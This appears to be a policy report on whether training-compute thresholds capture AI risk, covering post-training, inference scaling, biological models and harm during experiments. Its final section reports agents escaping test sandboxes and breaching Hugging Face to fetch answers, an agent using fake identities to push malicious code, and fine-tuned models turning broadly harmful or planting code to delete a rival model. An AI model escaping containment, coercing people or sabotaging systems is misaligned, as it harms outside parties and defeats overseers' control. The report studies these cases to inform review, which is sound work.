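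The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, a company that makes coding software. In February it released Composer 1.5, whose post-training took more compute than the pretraining of its base model, according to Digital Applied, a digital marketing agency. In May it released Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Build Fast with AI's *Composer 2.5 review* reads a chart published at the launch as attributing 7.5 percent of the total compute to Moonshot's Kimi K2, 7.5 percent to the step from K2 to K2.5, and 85 percent to Cursor's own training. On that reading, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot, a ratio about 40 times the 14 percent in the earlier counting example.

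Cursor's 85 percent may include extra pretraining on code, which the company also did for the previous version, so the share for reinforcement learning alone may be smaller. Cursor also gets its base model free and sells a specialist product, which makes a high share more likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a comparable split.

| Model | Compute added to the base model (FLOP) | Compared with the base model's pretraining |
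|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft, 2025) | 4 × 10^19 | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia, 2025) | About 1.5 × 10^23 | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 | About 1–3% |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | Not published | Probably under 10% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor, 2026) | Not published | About 570% |

Epoch AI estimated the first two rows, which cover reinforcement learning only. Phi-4-reasoning's run was about the size of the fine-tuning run in the earlier example, which would cost about $30. Both models scored well on reasoning benchmarks. Their reinforcement learning could be so small partly because Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had done the same with OpenAI's o3-mini.

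This form of distillation makes training totals hard to interpret. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to turn six existing small models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, into reasoning models. If every example had been as long as the limit of 32,768 tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model had gone through them three times, its training would have taken 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what it took to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The distilled models reasoned better than the standard versions of the same models.

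Counting only the small model's training leaves out the compute used to train the large model that made the examples possible. Including that compute would give even the 1.5-billion-parameter model a higher total than DeepSeek-V3. The large model can also depend on distillation itself, since DeepSeek distilled part of V3's abilities from an earlier version of R1, which it had built on V3's predecessor.

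### Trading training compute for inference compute

Once training is over, a developer can still get more from a model by letting it do more work on each task. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1 percent of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a computer can check the answers. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

If a model solves a task in 1 percent of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 63 percent in 100 attempts and 99 percent in about 460. A weaker model that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time needs about ten times as many attempts. So if a checker can identify a correct answer, a smaller model with more attempts can replace a larger one, provided that its chance of success is not zero. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often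 than any particular wrong one.

In long reasoning, the model spends the extra compute on a single attempt that builds on its earlier steps, so it can solve problems that many short attempts would never solve. Running many agents at once combines the two approaches, since each agent reasons at length and the group tries many routes.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that a developer who samples repeatedly and filters out bad answers could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using about 32 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique saves around one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one of the other. Combining techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude.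 For tasks with answers that are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a million times more inference compute might cut training compute by a factor of 1,000. Their examples included hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports a similar rate. It groups models by estimated training compute and compares how many tokens the best in each group needed for the same score. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude fewer tokens for each order of magnitude more training compute. That is a factor of 25, but these two counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. On a benchmark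 of reasoning over long documents, the rate was about one for one.

However, the number of tokens doesn't directly measure compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Suppose both models are the best size for their training compute under the corrected 2022 formula. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25 |
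| Parameters | 96 billion | 312 billion |
| Tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond | 1,600,000 | 111,300 |
| Inference compute for one run of the test (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10^17 | 6.9 × 10^16 |

The smaller model uses only 4.4 times as many FLOP for inference as the larger one. Training it takes 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP, but each run of the test takes 2.4 × 10^17 more, so the larger model uses less compute overall only after about 38 million runs. A company selling to the public passes that point quickly. Someone who needs a hard task done once or a thousand times uses less compute with the smaller model, which a training threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would exempt.

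The exchange between training and inference compute has limits. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores leveled off once models used enough tokens, although newer models leveled off at higher token counts. Public data are sparse, training compute for most closed models is estimated by outsiders, and the benchmarks are mostly scientific or easy to check. He also did not study repeated sampling with a filter, which suits checkable tasks best.

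Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain some of these patterns by treating problem-solving as a random search through a network of skills that the model has learned. Each step uses compute and may fail. They derive formulas for the compute needed and the chance of success when a model uses long reasoning, repeated sampling, majority voting or branching searches. Accuracy rises by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute. Their theory also predicts that reasoning can bring out an ability abruptly even where making the model larger has stopped helping. If so, a large amount of inference compute can sometimes add abilities that more training compute would not.

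The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that the shift to reinforcement learning leads mainly to more inference. In two charts OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 percent, while 100 times as much inference raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord concluded that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching 100 times the inference would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

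Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. But it notes that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that in one study a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in reinforcement learning compute. It adds that reinforcement learning can teach models tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

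### A search that leaves the training total unchanged

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

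As a rough estimate, suppose each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without a break and the model used a trillion parameters for each token. The agents would have written about 1.6 × 10^11 tokens at 2 × 10^12 FLOP each, or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP in all. Reading documents and one another's work would have added more. None of this compute counts toward the model's training compute.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve but not the scale of the search. Mathematical proofs also suit this kind of effort unusually well because a computer can check them, so the result does not show that 10,000 agents would do as well on tasks without a reliable check.

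Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that existing compute thresholds do not cover inference. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when the model can reason at length or make many attempts. At the rate Villalobos and Atkinson give for trading training compute for sampling, making up for that 100-fold reduction would take about 1,000 times as much inference per task, and scores on many tasks would probably level off first. The 10^24 figure is best read as possible for some tasks whose answers can be checked.

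Developers can also use inference to produce training data. A developer can have a model work on problems at great length, keep the good solutions and train a new model of similar size to produce them more directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in roughly this way in 2017, by training on the moves its own search had found. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell whether AI companies do this with language models, but the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given score is falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the data cheaper to produce. The new model could become more capable with no increase in training compute, unless the developer also counted the inference that produced the data, as the EU's AI Act requires for synthetic data.

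### Can a broader compute count fix this?

The simplest reply is to add post-training compute to the total, which works when post-training uses a lot of compute. For Composer 2.5, counting only the base model would miss 85 percent of the compute. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning needs enormous increases in compute to keep improving models, that compute will also become harder to overlook.

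Adding post-training compute to the base model's total works badly when post-training is small and effective. DeepSeek-R1's total is only 1 to 3 percent above its base model's, so the two would fall on the same side of almost any threshold. One possible fix is a separate, lower limit for post-training. The research group MIRI proposes an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. On the estimates above, the post-training limit would ban Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reinforcement learning but probably not DeepSeek-R1's, and Phi-4-reasoning's would be 2,500 times below the limit. Post-training totals also tend to leave out some compute, such as that used to train the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

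Supporters of compute thresholds can also reply that post-training brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, and there is good evidence for this. Many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied became effective only in large models. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes its results to potential already present in the pretrained model. Sasha Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* says Cursor found that lowering pretraining loss improved the results of later reinforcement learning. Even after using so much compute on post-training, Cursor announced in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

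In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. He also compared two open OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On easier tests, the smaller model gained as much or more.

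This reply holds for cumulative compute. An experiment on a model trained with 10^21 FLOP is very unlikely to produce a frontier model, even with very good post-training, so a company could reasonably give it less scrutiny. The reply doesn't justify a threshold on a run's own compute, because experimenters can start from a strong base model that someone else trained, such as Kimi K2.5.

Another reply is that heavy inference costs so much that few people can use it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the AI policy research center GovAI, predicts that if performance depends on inference, companies will be able to serve fewer copies of each new model at once, and the first human-level systems will cost more to run. It also predicts that a stolen model will be somewhat less valuable, presumably because the thief would need many chips to use it well. At Heim and Koessler's price,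 the Navier–Stokes search in the rough calculation would have cost about $220,000. The actual cost would probably have been several times higher, because chips run less efficiently in inference, and few individuals could pay that much.

The protection does not last long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Many useful tasks were never expensive. For example, the smaller model's run of GPQA Diamond in the worked example would cost about 20 cents. A high cost per attempt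 also matters less when one success is enough to do harm, as it may be in a cyberattack.

Cost is the weakest safeguard against experiments inside AI companies, which own the chips and want to know what their models can do with a great deal of compute. To flag a search like the one on Navier–Stokes, a company would have to set a limit on the inference compute of each experiment. By the rough estimate above, that search used about three times MIRI's proposed compute limit for a post-training run.

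## Specialized models, with biology as the main case

General models learn from trillions of words on many subjects, and lawmakers chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP with those models in mind. A specialized model learns from one kind of data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and can become very good at one kind of task with far less training compute. If that task is dangerous, the model can be dangerous even when its training compute is below any threshold set for general models.

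### Why compute is a weaker guide in a narrow field

General scaling laws describe how well models predict text, while biological sequence models apply similar methods to proteins and DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, so a protein language model treats it as a sentence in a 20-letter alphabet and learns to fill in missing letters. This teaches the model patterns left by evolution, such as which changes a protein can tolerate. Researchers can use it to judge whether a mutation will damage a protein, or to propose new proteins. DNA models work the same way with four letters.

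These models can be small partly because the data they train on is limited. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. If each has 200 letters, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for text also suits proteins, a model trained once on all of them would have 70 billion parameters and need about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That would be about 1/170 of California's threshold.

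Heim and Koessler would set a separate threshold for a field only if compute strongly predicts risk there and the threshold would not catch too many developers. They are unsure that biology meets either condition. Specialized biological tools use about 100 times less compute than general models, few researchers have studied their scaling laws, and data quality matters much more to their capabilities. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also leaves open how well compute tracks the capability and risk of these tools.

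Later evidence is mixed. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that the company's protein models solve harder design problems as they get larger, although the company sells access to them. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* compares models of three designs and several sizes, all trained on microbial DNA, and concludes that the quality and diversity of the data matter as much as model size. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be.

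Comparing FLOP across tasks is even less useful. The DNA model Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. Because the two models do different jobs, this ratio doesn't show which would be easier to misuse.

### How large biological models are

The 2023 US executive order on AI set a separate, lower threshold for biology, which covered any model trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

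*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) compares the training compute of several biological and general models. The table adds the smaller version of Evo 2, whose compute comes from the usual formula, and EDEN, a DNA model from Basecamp Research, which published the FLOP figure.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
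|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 (2024) | Microbial DNA | 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | DNA from all forms of life | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Proteins | 98 billion | 0.77 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| EDEN, largest version (2026) | Microbial DNA | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.95 × 10^24 | 20 |
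| Evo 2, larger version (2025) | DNA from all forms of life | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Mostly text | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.64 × 10^25 | Outside the biology rule |

Basecamp Research describes EDEN as comparable in scale to GPT-4-class models, which is generous. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that outsiders estimate took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, at least five times EDEN's total. Even the largest biological models in the table would fall below the EU's general threshold.

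The smaller version of Evo 2 shows how arbitrary a fixed cutoff can be. It was trained on the same DNA dataset as the larger version but would have fallen 6 percent below the 10^23 threshold. Evo 1 used about one-eighth of the threshold compute. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports new, working genes designed with Evo 1 and a version of it with 50 percent more pretraining. By the usual formula, the extended version took only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

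Most biological models are much smaller than these. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* described a database of 1,196 models, most with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Known training compute ranges from 10^17 FLOP, which an A100 chip at peak speed performs in about five minutes, to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, which usually puts compute at the center of its analyses, thinks data limit progress in biology more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities that people could misuse.

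### Ratings of biological tools by risk

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of biological AI tools in 2025. Zakaria (2026) describes its design in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. It found 1,131 tools and picked 57 at the frontier. It assessed what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could obtain it, and combined the results into one score.

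RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning it recommended action, and 15 amber, meaning they needed a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Over 60 percent of the red tools, or at least eight, were open source and so already available to anyone.

Nobody outside the project can test whether compute predicts these ratings. Compute is not among the criteria that Zakaria describes, and Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the 57 tools. Indirect evidence suggests that compute would predict the ratings poorly. Zakaria notes that developers can build many such tools with modest compute and open data, and developers in 24 countries produced the 57 finalists. Few publicly known biological models exceed 10^23 FLOP, so most of the red tools were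 probably below the executive order's threshold.

Like a compute threshold, the index is an initial filter meant to pick out tools for deeper testing, but it requires more expert work. Its ratings are judgments about what a tool could contribute to harm, and a red rating does not show that anyone could cause harm with that tool alone.

### Leaving dangerous data out

Evo 2 is a useful test of how much a model's abilities depend on its training data. Its developers deliberately left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and then checked what the model could do with such viruses.

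Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 was bad at predicting the kind of genome left out of its training data. They also found no correlation between its scores and 18 sets of laboratory measurements on proteins from viruses that infect humans, although the same method worked well for bacterial and human proteins. When they tried to use the model to generate proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random.

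The removed genomes would have added very little to the FLOP count. Viral proteins make up about 2 percent of UniProtKB, a leading protein database. If the removed genomes had been the same share of Evo 2's training data, including them would have raised its total from 2.25 × 10^24 to about 2.30 × 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP-only rule would treat the two versions alike, although the version trained on those genomes would probably have an ability that the other almost entirely lacks. The rule would also exempt a much smaller model trained mainly on the removed genomes.

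Data filtering protects best while the developer controls the model. Evo 2's parameters are public, and Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get around the filtering. Such training would probably take a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a compute threshold would cover it only if the original training counted toward the total.

Few developers filter their training data. Only 3.2 percent of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database have any documented safeguards, and more than half of those are general language models. Among specialized biological models, 1.4 percent have documented safeguards, and about a third of those, roughly six models, filter their training data.

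### General models that run specialized tools

If general models could do everything that specialized ones can, a threshold aimed at general models would cover much of the danger from biology. General models have come closer to this. In April 2026, NTI reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 30 percent of the problems that a panel of experts could not solve in a biological data-analysis test. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a version of its technology built for biology and drug discovery. These results show general models matching or passing specialists at analyzing data and planning research, but they do not show that a general model can design a protein or genome as well as a purpose-built one.

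A general model does not need that skill if it can operate a tool that has it. GPT-Rosalind's software connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and Basecamp Research (2026) has made EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine models available through Claude, so scientists can use them in conversation. Zakaria thinks such connections could make misuse easier, because the general model supplies planning and technical skill that the user lacks. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the risk of combining general models with biological tools varies from tool to tool.

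Like any agent test, connecting the two adds no training compute, so a reviewer would have to ask which tools the agent can use.

Computer skills are only part of what someone would need to cause harm. NTI describes a randomized trial in which language models, as of mid-2025, gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on lab work. A second study found higher completion rates with AI but was too small to be conclusive, and a third found that AI helped substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. Much stronger models have since come out, so the first result may no longer hold.

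### Choosing a trigger for one field

The simplest option is to set a lower compute threshold for each risky field. In early 2024, Epoch AI found only one biological model above 10^23 FLOP, xTrimoPGLM, so a threshold at that level would have required little work at first. But more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it, and Epoch AI later estimated that the compute of the largest protein language models grows about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, developers working at a tenth of the threshold would reach it in less than two years.

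The executive order's biology threshold also had a gap, because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens, so its training data could include every known protein sequence and still be mostly text. Neither the biology threshold nor the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then apply. Galactica, a 2022 science model, was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on data that included protein and gene databases, but it probably fell outside the biology threshold because most of its data was text.

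Lowering the threshold enough to cover small hazardous models would burden ordinary science, because universities and small companies can afford runs of that size. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, and one of 10^22 about $7,000. Universities produce most public biological models, and most of these have nothing to do with dangerous organisms. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database are fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, so a rule based on cumulative compute would also cover many small projects just because of the model they started from.

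A trigger based on training data would be closer to the source of the hazard. Developers know what data they plan to use, and a company that logs each job's datasets could apply the trigger automatically. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's 2026 database with known training data, 38 used GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences. Flagging only this source would send fewer than 4 percent of those models to review. A data trigger would also catch a fine-tuning run that uses little compute but includes sensitive data, such as one meant to teach a model what its developer had filtered out of the original training data.

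Much of the work flagged by a data trigger would still be valuable. For example, EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned a protein model on coronavirus data and identified all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report of August 2026 recommends protecting some of the datasets and tools that are driving medical advances. A data trigger should therefore lead to a quick review by a biologist rather than a ban. The trigger works less well for outside regulators, because companies increasingly train on private data, and for general models, because their training text touches on almost every subject.

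Tests of what a model can do are the most direct trigger, but they come after training, and few developers run them. Only 2.3 percent of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database report any risk-related evaluation, and 68 percent of those are frontier language models. Experts NTI interviewed say a test result cannot guide policy until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Brixi and colleagues' checks on Evo 2 are a good example of what a developer can do before release.

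A company deciding which experiments to review would probably do best to ask about the data and the task before training and test the model afterwards. A biologist would then look at a $30 fine-tuning run on sensitive virus data before it started. The company could go ahead with a run as large as Evo 2's if that data were removed, and test the model before release. Someone would have to keep the list of sensitive data up to date, and a biologist would have to decide the cases that the list does not settle.

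## Harmful behavior in low-compute experiments

An experiment can cause harm while it runs, aside from anything the finished model could later help someone do. The danger during the run depends on the model's ability, its access to files, passwords and networks, and the behavior that training has instilled, such as a tendency to cheat when a task is too hard. Training compute is a rough guide to ability but a poor guide to behavior, which a tiny amount of training can change. It is no guide to access, which an engineer can widen by changing one line in a settings file.

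### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test involved no training, and OpenAI had left out the safeguards it applies to the models its customers use so that it could measure the agents' full ability.

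The isolated computers, or sandboxes, had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an OpenAI server that supplied software packages and had internet access. Many jobs shared the same login for this server. Agents left one another messages on it and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. They then used login credentials that users had left exposed to search Hugging Face for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the main intrusion ended.

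The behavior had begun two months earlier, in reinforcement learning runs on ordinary work. On May 8, an agent could not open some files it needed for a spreadsheet, so it tried to get online through the package server. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing protein database file. OpenAI later found that probing of its systems and unauthorized messages became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. The run reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July test. OpenAI has not published the FLOP of these runs, but a reviewer could not have learned from that figure that some tasks were impossible or that cheating earned a reward.

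A useful review of the July test would have covered what the sandbox could reach and with whose login, what agents were likely to do when they got stuck, and who was monitoring them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 percent were among those 198. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs, but not in this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

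A single review before the test might still have approved it, because OpenAI had checked the sandbox and did not know about the flaws in the package server. Staff also had a warning on June 27, when a security alert led them to an earlier ExploitGym run and its message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Reviewers therefore need to be able to reconsider an experiment after it starts.

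After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. Those changes require no training, so two experiments with the same cumulative training compute could differ in this risk by a factor of 100.

### Access by design and by mistake

Two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, agents attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against hacking.

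In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The table combines AISI's counts with the nine Mythos 5 runs reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

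| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test's scope | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

All seven models had internet access, so access alone does not explain the attacks. Ability and instilled behavior must also have mattered, but the table does not show how much each contributed. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

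AISI did not train a model either. A reviewer would have asked why the agents needed open internet access to download a few tools, and whether anyone would watch them live. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

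Asking the model about its intentions would have given a reviewer little protection. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

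A written plan can also be wrong about whether a model has internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the internet. A reviewer who read only the plan would have approved it on a false assumption, so someone has to test the connection.

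### Broad changes from a narrow fine-tuning run

Training can also instil harmful behavior with very little compute. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code, written in response to prompts that had not asked for it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

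Such a run needs little compute. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples goes once through 5,000 training examples of 500 tokens each, the run takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^6), or about 10^18 FLOP. That is a hundred-millionth of California's threshold, and at Heim and Koessler's price it would cost less than a dollar.

Betley's team also trained some control models on secure code and others on insecure code that the prompts requested for a harmless purpose, such as teaching. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the controls did not show the effect. Runs of the same size therefore had very different results, depending on what the examples implied.

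Domingues and colleagues tested how widely the effect occurs. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, such as incorrect financial advice, and for 12 of the datasets also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They then scored the models on eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behavior, they calculated

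Shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If the rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, the shift is 0.25. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. The table gives each model's average over all the datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
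| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between size and shift is −0.12, close to zero. The smallest model changed about as much as models two to eight times its size, though parameter count is only a stand-in for training compute. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of general skill, so some of its bad answers may have come from lost ability. The fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which may be why that model barely changed. Each model had only one training run per dataset.

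The original method seems less reliable than the effect in general. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero across the eight models on the eight questions Betley's team had used, although the models became more discriminatory. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Researchers also disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, favors the explanation that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training.

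Checking the training data would catch some of these runs but not all. Other researchers have caused emergent misalignment with examples that look harmless individually, such as statements of aesthetic preference. A company has to test a fine-tuned model on unrelated questions to find out whether its behavior has changed.

### Harmful code during training

A model can also misbehave before a training run ends, especially when a computer executes the code it writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Missing Half*, using eight set-ups built on small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems, with a program that ran each answer and rewarded correct ones. They also added background stories to the instructions. In one, a developer named Bob complained that a rival team's new model, stored in a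 named file, would make his work worthless. The researchers checked whether the model being trained hid harmful commands in its answers, such as one that deleted the file.

They wrote 108 such stories. A third contained explicit instructions to do harm, a third hinted at it, and a third gave only the background. A story counted as risky if harmful code appeared at least once during its training run, which normally lasted 20 steps. The table gives the share of risky stories, averaged over ten kinds of harm, including tampering with results, filling up storage and leaking data.

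| Model | Told to do harm | Given a hint | Given background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7% | 49.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning switched on | 48.3% | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched on | 20.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 85.6% | 74.4% |

The last column is the most worrying, because nobody had suggested any harm. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest figure there, 74.4 percent. Qwen3-8B, which has about the same number of parameters, scored less than a third as much.

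The reasoning models looked safer mainly because they concentrated on the programming problem and ignored the story. Zhang and colleagues then put the story in a file next to the problem and had the models look through the folder with shell commands. With background only, the score rose from 3.3 to 84.2 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 5.8 to 69.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. The models started from the same parameters, and the increase came from letting them act as agents.

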